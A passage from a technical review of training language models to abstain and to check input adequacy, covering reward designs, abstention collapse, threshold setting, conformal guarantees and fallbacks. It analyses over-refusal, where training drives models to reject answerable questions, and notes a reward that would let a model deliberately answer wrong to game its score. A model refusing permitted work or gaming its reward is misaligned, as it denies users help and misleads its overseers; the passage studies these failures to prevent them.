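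The division by the standard deviation probably contributed. In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, the abstentions have an advantage of +1 whether they earn 0.05 points or 0.5. The starting point mattered too. When Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching and reasoning by a stronger model, it abstained only 23.9% of the time, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining. When a model already succeeds fairly often, more of its groups contain a right answer that beats the abstentions.

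In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the score for abstaining on multiple-choice medical exam questions. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. If abstaining scores r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) / 2.

| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: abstained | Granite 2B: right | Qwen3 4B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: right |
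|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15.0% | 16% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48.0% |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstention rate jumped as soon as the threshold passed its average accuracy, the point at which answering everything becomes worse than abstaining on everything. Qwen's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and its abstention rate rose much more gradually. This matches the first condition for collapse, but Jha and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test that condition, and their test set had only about 100 questions.

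The condition may be common in practice. Che and colleagues note that only three of more than 36 leading models had a positive total on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that scores each factual question 1, 0 or −1, when it launched in 2025. The others gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Yet ternary rewards have also worked. TruthRL (2025) uses scores of 1, 0 and −1, and its developers reported fewer false answers without runaway refusal. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built on it in *TIAR* and found that accuracy held up. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because both methods use a penalty of 1, so GRPO treating every penalty as 1 changes nothing. They also suggest that those training sets were easy enough that answering everything gave a positive average reward. This is plausible, but they inferred it rather than measuring it.

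When Gao and colleagues reran TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, the final Llama model abstained on 53.6% of questions and the final Qwen model on 83.0%. Both models started with accuracy well below 50%, so the first condition probably held. Neither model rejected everything, but Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Collapse can evidently be partial, and a developer who checks only for total refusal could miss it.

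### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty of the question

Some fixes give a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, scores each attempt at a question based on the whole group of attempts. If at least one is right, KARL treats the question as solvable, so right answers score 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers −1. Early in training, KARL also uses plain right-or-wrong scores on part of the data, so that groups without a right answer can't push the model into abstaining.

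The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Compared with the ternary reward, KARL gave 7.8 more right answers per 100 questions and 5.2 more wrong ones. KARL is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For a medical system, the more cautious model trained with the ternary reward could be preferable.

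TIAR makes a smaller change. It keeps the ternary reward and GRPO's usual advantage calculation, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of answers in the group that were right. Each abstention therefore gains 0.67 if one of six answers was right and loses 0.67 if five of six were.

Pan and colleagues make this adjustment after the normalisation because raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions would also raise the group's average score and so shrink the advantage of the rare right answers. When they changed the reward directly instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

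TIAR's gains were modest. It beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Setting the adjustment to 0.3 of its normal strength made both abstention and accuracy collapse. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear whether the method is sensitive to this choice or results vary a lot between runs.

The search-agent study tested a third version, AWA-RL. The developer first measures the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. Abstaining then earns a base reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with a 30% chance, abstaining earns 0.70 if γ is 1 but only 0.21 if γ is 0.2. During training, the method also lowers this reward whenever the model abstains more often than expected. If the model abstains on a whole batch, the reward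 drops to −1.

This prevented the total collapse. With γ at 0.2, the model that started without the worked examples got 45.9% right and abstained on 24.6%. The next table shows the results when training started from the model that had seen those examples.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
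| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward, and its share of right answers was 4.1 percentage points higher. That γ was the best of several settings that Zhang and colleagues compared on the same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on a new task.

None of these three methods can learn from a group made up entirely of abstentions. KARL and AWA-RL give all eight attempts the same score, and TIAR makes no adjustment when there are no answers to count. Because the methods can do little to reverse a collapse into constant abstention, they have to prevent it.

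Difficulty-based rewards also train the model to recognise hard questions, which is different from recognising unfit inputs. If a model guesses at random eight times on a four-option question about a missing image, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90). If any guess is right, KARL would treat the question as solvable and penalise abstaining. It could also reward abstaining on a sharp scan of a rare disease, because the model usually gets it wrong even though the scan is fit. These rewards are useful for questions the model might not know how to answer, but they can train an input check to accept unfit inputs and reject fit ones.

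### Credit for naming what is missing

A model can say "I don't know" without understanding the input. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore splits the reward for unanswerable questions. The model gets 0.3 points for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. A second model judges the explanation using a reference explanation. On answerable questions, the model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

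Training a model with 3 billion parameters raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1%. The share of these questions on which it both abstained and correctly explained the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The same training without any unanswerable questions raised this accuracy to 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 percentage points.

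The credit for explanations improved the explanations, but it didn't prevent false rejections. The model wrongly abstained on 20.4% of answerable questions with the credit and 17.2% without it. The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions made the real difference:

| Score for abstaining on an answerable question | False rejections | Answerable questions right | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
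|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

The explanations are still worth having, because a nurse who reads "the macula is in shadow" rather than just "ungradable" knows what to fix when retaking the photograph. The model also needs examples of good explanations before reinforcement learning begins. Without them, it learned to abstain on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but explained the problem correctly on only 8.5%.

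### Answering everything during training

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer applies Chow's threshold only when the system is in use, by withholding any answer whose reported confidence is too low.

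The squared term rewards honest confidence because the average penalty is smallest when the model reports the true probability that its answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 loses 0.21 points on average, while reporting 1 loses 0.30.

The points for a right answer are also necessary. With only the squared term, a model with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.76 points by trying its best and reporting 0.4, but could get 1 point by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0. Adding 2 points for a right answer raises the average for trying to 1.56, while the wrong answer still gets 1. Che and colleagues prove that the weight on correctness must be greater than 1 to remove this incentive at every probability of being right.

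Because the model always answers, every attempt gives information about whether it was right, and the factor p(1 − p) doesn't appear. On the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to about 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had earlier trained models on a similar combination of correctness and confidence.

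The developer should not build the threshold into the training score by giving every report below it the same score. Although the system would withhold all those answers anyway, training would no longer push the model's reports out of that range, and in simulations this made the results worse.

In these experiments, a small added component read the model's confidence from its internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence stated in words, which may behave differently. The method also trains confidence in the answer, which Wagner's experiments showed is a weak guide to whether the input was fit. A developer with labelled inputs could use the same squared score to train an adequacy score, setting Y to 1 for a fit input and 0 for an unfit one.

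Answering everything is harmless when a program just grades the text and discards it. An agent that did the same would delete the file or send the payment every time, which is acceptable in a disposable copy of the environment but not on a live system. The agent also has to give its confidence score before it acts, because a low score after a deletion comes too late to prevent it.

### Scoring with labels for fit and unfit inputs

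A ternary reward gives the same 0 points for abstaining on a useless scan and on a perfectly readable one. If the developer knows which inputs are fit, the score can treat these cases differently. Gu and colleagues did this in a method called Judge-Then-Solve, whose main reward is as follows:

| Question | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the necessary information | −1 | 1 | 0 |
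| Lacks necessary information | 1 | n/a | 0 |

This reward does not penalize wrong answers to fit questions, so the model never gains by abstaining just because a question is hard. It trains only the input check, so a system that also needs to withhold doubtful answers would need a separate confidence threshold.

The method also requires the model to start by writing a short judgement of whether the question contains enough information. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and abstain. It earns extra points for following this format and for giving a final response that agrees with its judgement. A small adjustment of up to 0.1 points favours shorter reasoning when the model wrongly answers an unfit question, and longer reasoning when it fails on a fit one. Before reinforcement learning, the model is trained on 1,091 examples of the format.

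Gu and colleagues designed this to close what they call the detection-to-abstention gap, in which a model detects that information is missing but answers anyway. They compared it with an instruction to check the question first and with reinforcement learning on the main reward alone. The last column is the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, where 100% is chance level.

| Model and method | Unfit: gap noticed | Unfit: abstained | Fit: answered | Fit: correct | Sum of error rates |
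|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% | 47.7% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% | 47.9% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Instruction only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 35.4% |
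| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 37.4% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 32.9% |

The DeepSeek model's improvement is large and can't come from caution alone. Its abstention rate on unfit questions rose by nearly 70 percentage points, while it falsely rejected 7.6% of the fit ones. The 5-point loss in correct answers still matters, particularly if most of a system's inputs are fit.

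For Qwen, the result is less impressive. Judge-Then-Solve made the model act on almost every gap it noticed, but it noticed hardly more gaps than it did with a simple instruction, which costs far less than training. The remaining failures are mostly failures of detection. Each configuration also had only one training run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. (Gu and colleagues give 77.8% in one place and 69.4% in their main results for how often Qwen noticed a gap after plain reinforcement learning, so that model's gap may be smaller than the figure quoted earlier suggests.)

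Even this reward favours blanket rejection if the training set contains too many unfit inputs. Let u be the share of unfit inputs and a the model's accuracy on fit ones. Under the main reward, rejecting everything earns

u − (1 − u) = 2u − 1,

while answering everything earns (1 − u)a. Rejecting everything is better when

u > (1 + a) / (2 + a).

At 90% accuracy, this is about 66%. Without the 1-point penalty for abstaining on fit inputs, it would be about 47%. The format and consistency points don't change the comparison, because either policy can earn them all.

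A model that can tell fit inputs from unfit ones gets more reward than either policy, whatever the share of unfit inputs, but the collapse experiments show that training doesn't always reach the best policy. If the same mechanism applies to this reward, keeping the unfit share well below 66% removes one of the conditions for collapse.

Exceeding the limit doesn't always cause a collapse. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a set in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. One of their rewards gave credit for a correct answer or a correct abstention. Rejecting everything would have earned 0.6 points per question and answering everything at most 0.4, yet accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 2 percentage points.

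Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested a reward that penalizes reasoning that continues after the model first identifies missing information. Before training, models typically identified it within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. The new reward improved abstention performance by 14.7% on average, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points and shortened the reasoning by 44%. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. The models' instructions included a warning that information might be missing, which may have made it easier to learn to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

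Agents need a harsher score, because acting in an unfit environment can destroy something. Suppose this costs D points, and stopping in a fit environment costs F. Rejecting everything is then the better blanket policy when

u > (a + F) / (a + F + 1 + D).

With a = 0.9, F = 1 and D = 4, the limit falls from 66% to about 28%. A training set split evenly between safe and unsafe folders would be well above that. To avoid this, the developer can include more safe environments or raise the penalty for stopping needlessly. The developer can also keep D small during training and account for the full harm of a mistake when setting the threshold for deployment.

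## Setting the threshold and choosing what follows a rejection

A trained check gives each input an adequacy score, and a threshold determines whether the system accepts or rejects the input. The developer can choose the threshold after training, once they know how serious a mistake would be and what will happen to rejected inputs. The same check can then be used with a strict threshold in one clinic and a lenient one in another.

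### What each outcome costs

If going ahead with a fit input costs nothing, the other outcomes have these costs:

| | Fit input | Unfit input |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | A |
| Reject | K + F | K |

A is the average harm from acting on an unfit input. K is the loss from the fallback, which is whatever happens after a rejection. F is the extra loss if the rejected input was fit, such as the delay of a result a patient could have had at once.

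Suppose the score s is calibrated, so that an input with score s has that probability of being fit. Going ahead then costs (1 − s)A on average, and rejecting costs K + sF. Going ahead is cheaper when

s > (A − K) / (A + F).

If F is zero, the threshold is 1 − K/A, which is Chow's rule with the cost of rejecting measured as a share of the cost of an error. Hendrickx and colleagues note that rejecting must cost less than an error, since otherwise the system would do better by always going ahead. When K equals A, the threshold is zero and the system never rejects.

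Suppose accepting an unreadable photograph of a retina causes an average loss of 100 units. The table compares two fallbacks for a photograph with a score of 0.8.

| Fallback | K | F | Threshold | Cost of going ahead | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse takes another photograph | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 20 | 1 |
| The patient loses a day visiting another clinic | 30 | 10 | 0.64 | 20 | 38 |

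The system should reject this photograph in the first case and accept it in the second. The Thai clinics combined a strict threshold with the second kind of fallback.

K should account for the chance that the fallback fails. If one retake in five still leads to a visit to the other clinic, K for a retake is about 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 units, and the threshold drops to about 0.93.

The formula also relies on the score being a true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and describes methods that choose the threshold by minimising total cost instead. To do this, the developer tries several thresholds on labelled examples and adds up the costs. Here are some invented results for 1,000 photographs, 100 of them unfit:

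| Threshold | Unfit accepted | Fit rejected | Total cost with a retake | Total cost with a lost visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 3,090 | 5,900 |
| Medium | 12 | 80 | 1,368 | 7,040 |
| Strict | 3 | 300 | 697 | 15,210 |

Accepting every photograph would cost 10,000, so the strict threshold is worse than no check if the patient has to make a visit after each rejection.

### Keeping the decision outside the model

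A developer could instead tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide whether to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right answer. The size of the penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained.

The researchers then used ordinary code to apply Chow's threshold to the models' stated confidence. On a very hard academic exam with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where abstaining on everything scores 0. But all ten models still scored below zero, because a threshold can't correct badly inflated confidence. For example, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

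Training a better score helps more, at least on familiar data. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to predict whether answers from Qwen3-14B were right, then calibrated it on held-out questions. Using the selector instead of the original model's calibrated confidence raised coverage on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the answering model itself by reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. On a second set of questions, where the researchers deliberately kept the TriviaQA calibration, the selector scored worse than always abstaining.

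### A threshold with a guarantee

The harm a decision would do is sometimes too hard to estimate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot disengaging. The paper's method needs only a limit on the error rate among accepted inputs and a tolerated probability δ of exceeding that limit. For an input check, an error is an accepted input that is unfit for the task.

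1. Score a set of labelled inputs that played no part in training.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Find the highest error rate b that is still plausible given those counts, by solving Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.
4. Search for the most lenient threshold that keeps b below the limit. Because the search tries several thresholds, divide δ by the number tried.

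With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To support a limit of 1% with 95% confidence at a single threshold fixed in advance, the developer needs 299 accepted inputs, none of them unfit. If one is unfit, the developer needs 473.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a classifier that was right on 93.5% of small photographs in ten classes. With an error limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence, it kept 78.6% of new images and misclassified 0.92% of those. On a harder set with 100 classes, it kept only 21% of images with an error limit of 2%.

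Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, uses a simpler calculation. Let L(λ) be the share of all n held-out inputs that the system answers wrongly at threshold λ. The developer picks the lowest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 held-out inputs and a limit α of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers.

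This basic version gives a weaker guarantee. It holds on average over all the held-out sets the developer might have drawn, so the error rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. It also counts errors as a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so it is informative only alongside the coverage, the share of inputs the system accepts. A system that accepts only 10% of its inputs could be wrong on half of those and still meet a 5% limit, and one that rejects everything meets any limit.

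Guaranteeing a low error rate for every camera or patient group takes much more data than guaranteeing it overall. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted examples a developer needs for an 80% chance of proving that the error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 examples, and fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. A small clinic may therefore have too few examples to certify even a good check.

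### When new inputs differ from the held-out ones

These guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. A new camera or a different group of patients can break that assumption without any visible error.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that chose among fixed options, after changing the subject matter, the mix of cases or the options. The error rate among accepted inputs was supposed to stay within 10%. With the paper's learned risk score and a certified threshold, it exceeded that limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. It exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 tests when the score was the highest answer probability, certified in the same way, and in 9 to 14 with a standard conformal method. A better score made the system more robust, but no method can give a guarantee for a change that its calibration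 data doesn't represent.

A threshold can exceed its error limit just because the proportion of hard inputs changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold exceeded its limit in nearly half of trials after hard questions became more common. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty kept the error under control for two of the three models.

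A threshold with a wide safety margin can tolerate some change in the data. *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, applied thresholds from one dataset to another, and omissions stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had kept errors well below the limit, which left room for the change but made the system less efficient.

Repairing a threshold can sharply reduce coverage. Priye and colleagues found that when only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting old examples can restore precision but lowers coverage. Reweighting doesn't help when similar-looking inputs now have different right answers. For a moderate change of that kind, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision but roughly halved coverage, and for a larger one the recalibrated system rejected everything. Their monitor detected a small change within 2,000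 inputs only 11.3% of the time. Developers therefore can't rely on a monitor alone, and should periodically have people label a fresh sample of accepted and rejected inputs at each site.

### Choosing a fallback

The best fallback depends on why the input is unfit and on who or what can supply the missing part.

| Fallback | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retake | The fault arose during capture and another attempt is cheap | The patient blinked |
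| Inspect further | The system can look up the missing fact | An agent lists a folder's contents before deleting it |
| Ask the user | Only the user knows, and the answer would change the action | Two customers are called J. Smith |
| Act on the usable part and say so | The rest of the task doesn't depend on the missing part | Assess the optic nerve and report that the macula was in shadow |
| Refer to a person | An expert or another instrument could settle the matter | A cataract blocks the camera's view |
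| Stop | Acting could do serious harm and nobody can supply the missing fact | A code freeze is in force and its owner is away |

For the system to choose among these, the rejection must specify what is missing and, where possible, the cause. If the macula is in shadow because the pupil is small, the nurse can try again after the patient has spent a few minutes in the dark, but if the cause is a cataract, the patient needs to see a specialist. Developers looking for false rejections can also check whether the stated cause is correct.

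Retakes need a limit. Suppose 70% of rejected photographs have a temporary problem that each retake fixes 70% of the time, while the rest are rejected because of cataracts, which no retake can fix. The first retake succeeds 49% of the time, the second 29% and the third only 12%, because after each failure the cause is more likely to be a cataract. Each retake also gives the check another chance to accept an unreadable photograph. If the check accepts unreadable photographs 10% of the time, then using the earlier figures, the third retake saves about 6 units in avoided visits but adds nearly 9 in expected harm, so the nurse should stop after two retakes.

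Further inspection needs a stopping rule too. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of the fallback. They trained a small network to estimate that value while a language model was still working on a problem. Phi-3 got 16% of all competition mathematics problems right. When it could withhold 90% of its answers, 64% of the remaining answers were correct with checking during the work, compared with 34% with the other methods tested. The difficulty of some problems evidently becomes clear only after work has begun. Abandoning a calculation does no damage, but an agent that stops partway through a task may leave files half moved, so it should do as much of this checking as possible before its first change.

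### Asking the user

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a mixture of these fallbacks. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits when the decision is consequential. This policy is reasonable, but the announcement gives no figures for how often the model asks needlessly or fails to ask.

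Tests of coding agents show how much a good question can help. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it started building.

| Model | Share of tasks passed without asking | After asking | With full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
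| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest after asking questions, at 67%. The very low scores without questions are probably due partly to the tests, which required particular input and output formats that an agent might not be able to guess. The instructions also told the agents to clarify such details, so the experiment measures the value of asking more than the agents' ability to notice that they need to ask.

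Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about what was missing. A separate coding agent then tried to fix the bugs.

| Who asked | Average number of questions | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| The trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
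| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The test had 250 reports, so the trained model's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three repairs. It also needed about 40% fewer questions, which is a clearer gain. When the researchers stopped rewarding questions that the user could answer, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking. Users could provide concrete details, such as an error message or a version number, but could not answer questions about the program's internal workings.

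An agent that asks about every instruction would catch every vague one, so *CLEAT* (2026) reports two figures. Its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including clear ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) guards against vague questions by hiding three to five facts in each task and revealing each one only when the agent asks about it specifically.

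*CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. Outside coding, too, an agent has no reason to ask which of two clients the user meant if it would save the report in the same folder either way.

### How false rejections add up

An error rate that seems low for a single decision can be disruptive over a long task. If a check wrongly stops a fraction f of sound steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless interruption in n steps is

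1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False rejection rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

If errors are independent, an agent that wrongly rejects its input on 2% of steps needlessly interrupts about 45% of 30-step tasks. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.17% per step. Errors that cluster, for example because one oddly named folder causes them all, would affect fewer tasks but interrupt each of them more often.

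It is better to use error-prone checks on fewer steps than to loosen every check, since false acceptances also accumulate. If exact tests can settle 24 of the 30 steps and only the other six go to a learned check with a 2% false rejection rate, the chance of a needless interruption falls to about 11%.

This suggests starting with quick, exact tests of whether the file arrived, whether it opens, and whether the folder exists. Statistical scores come next, such as a test for foreign images followed by a classifier for readability. A model's judgement comes last, for questions the earlier checks can't resolve, such as whether this is the folder the user meant.

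If every input had to pass every check, the order of the checks would affect the time and expense but not which inputs got through. False rejections fall because an exact test can settle a step on its own, which is safe only if the test covers everything the step depends on.

### Stricter checks for actions that are hard to undo

The cost formula also shows which steps deserve a strict check. Suppose a question to the user costs five minutes and F is zero. With invented figures for the harm, the thresholds differ enormously:

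| Action | Harm if the agent is mistaken | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 1 minute | None, since asking costs more than the mistake |
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 10 minutes | 0.50 |
| Email a customer | 200 minutes | 0.975 |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 10,000 minutes | 0.9995 |

A developer is unlikely to be able to show that a learned score meets the 0.9995 threshold for deletions. Even 95% confidence that fewer than 0.05% of accepted deletions are mistaken would require nearly 6,000 accepted examples without an error. For such actions, the agent should rely on exact tests and a person's approval where it can. It can also make a backup and confirm that it restores correctly. If the backup cuts the harm of a mistaken deletion to ten minutes, the threshold falls to 0.50.

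## Measuring whether the check is accurate and calibrated

A threshold of 0.99 makes sense only if about 99% of the inputs with that score are fit. To find out, a developer needs test inputs that weren't used to train the check or choose its threshold. These inputs should come from where the system will run. Someone who hasn't seen the check's result should label each one fit or unfit. For an agent's files and accounts, an exact test can do the labeling instead.

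### Error rates beside two trivial policies

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unfit. The check catches 90 of the unfit inputs and wrongly rejects 45 of the fit ones.

| Policy | Unfit inputs accepted | Fit inputs rejected | Sum of the two error rates | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 15% | 94.5% |
| Accept everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100% | 90% |
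| Reject everything | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | 10% |

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a quality check when most inputs are fit, because a program that accepts everything also scores well. In the Punjab study, the AI system's quality check was correct for 640 of 686 eyes (93.3%), while a program that accepted every eye would have been correct for 92.7%.

The names of the error rates can also mislead. Duggal and colleagues give that same check a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 8% because they count a gradable image as the "positive" result. Counting an ungradable image as positive would swap the two figures. Under their definition, a check that accepts every image also has a sensitivity of 100%.

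Neither error rate can be calculated from totals alone. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the AI rejected 947 of 4,537 photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, and expert graders rejected 596. If the AI's rejections included all 596, it wrongly rejected 351 readable photographs, or 9% of them. If they included none, it wrongly rejected 947, or 24%, and accepted every unreadable one. Finding the actual rates requires a table that compares the AI's verdict with the graders' for each image.

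### When unfit inputs become rarer

In the example, 90 of the check's 135 rejections are correct, or two in three. Suppose the clinic then trains its photographers, and the share of unfit photographs drops from 10% to 1%. Out of 10,000 photographs, 100 are now unfit, and the check still catches 90 of them. But it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 fit ones, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 rejections are now correct, or about 15%, although the check hasn't changed.

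For a share u of unfit inputs, a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate r, the share of rejections that are right (the precision) is

u(1 − a) / [u(1 − a) + (1 − u)r].

The same arithmetic applies to diagnosis. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the AI detected 93% of patients with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it. Because only 12.3% of the patients had the disease, just 60% of the AI's positive results were correct.

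A change in the share of unfit inputs can turn a useful check into a harmful one. In the earlier example, accepting an unreadable photograph costs 100 units, and sending a patient to another clinic costs 30, plus 10 more if the photograph was readable. If 10% of 10,000 photographs are unfit, accepting them all costs 100,000 units and using the check costs 55,000. If only 1% are unfit, accepting them all costs 10,000 and using the check costs 23,500. But if the nurse can retake a flagged photograph for 1 unit instead of sending the patient elsewhere, the check is still well worth using at 1% unfit, because the total cost falls to 1,585.

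As *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, AUROC stays the same whatever the mix of fit and unfit inputs, so a check with an excellent AUROC can still be wrong in most of its rejections.

The adequacy score also depends on the mix of inputs it came from. To correct it, the developer converts the score s to odds, s / (1 − s), and then calculates

corrected odds = odds × (ratio of fit to unfit in use) / (ratio of fit to unfit in training).

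A training set built from matched pairs might be half unfit, so its ratio of fit to unfit inputs is 1. If the check gives a photograph a 0.8 probability of being fit, the odds are 4. In a clinic where 10% of photographs are unfit, the ratio is 9, so the corrected odds are 36 and the probability that the photograph is fit is 0.973. In a clinic where 1% are unfit, the ratio is 99, so the corrected odds are 396 and the probability is 0.9975. With a threshold of 0.99, the nurse should retake the photograph in the first clinic but not in the second.

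This correction assumes that only the proportions have changed, not the kinds of defect.

A developer can estimate the new share of unfit inputs from the share R that the check rejects, since

u = (R − r) / (1 − a − r).

Given the error rates above, a rejection rate of 5.85% implies that 1% of inputs are unfit. When unfit inputs are rare, a small error in the false rejection rate can change this estimate a lot. If the true false rejection rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 5.85% would imply that 0.4% are unfit. Labelling a fresh sample is a safer way to estimate the share of unfit inputs.

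### Fit input or right answer

A system that checks its input and then answers needs to calibrate both the probability that the input is fit and the probability that the answer is right. Each probability needs its own labels. A program that always reported "no referral, 77% confident" for the German patients without a result would have well-calibrated confidence in its answers, even though it ignored every image.

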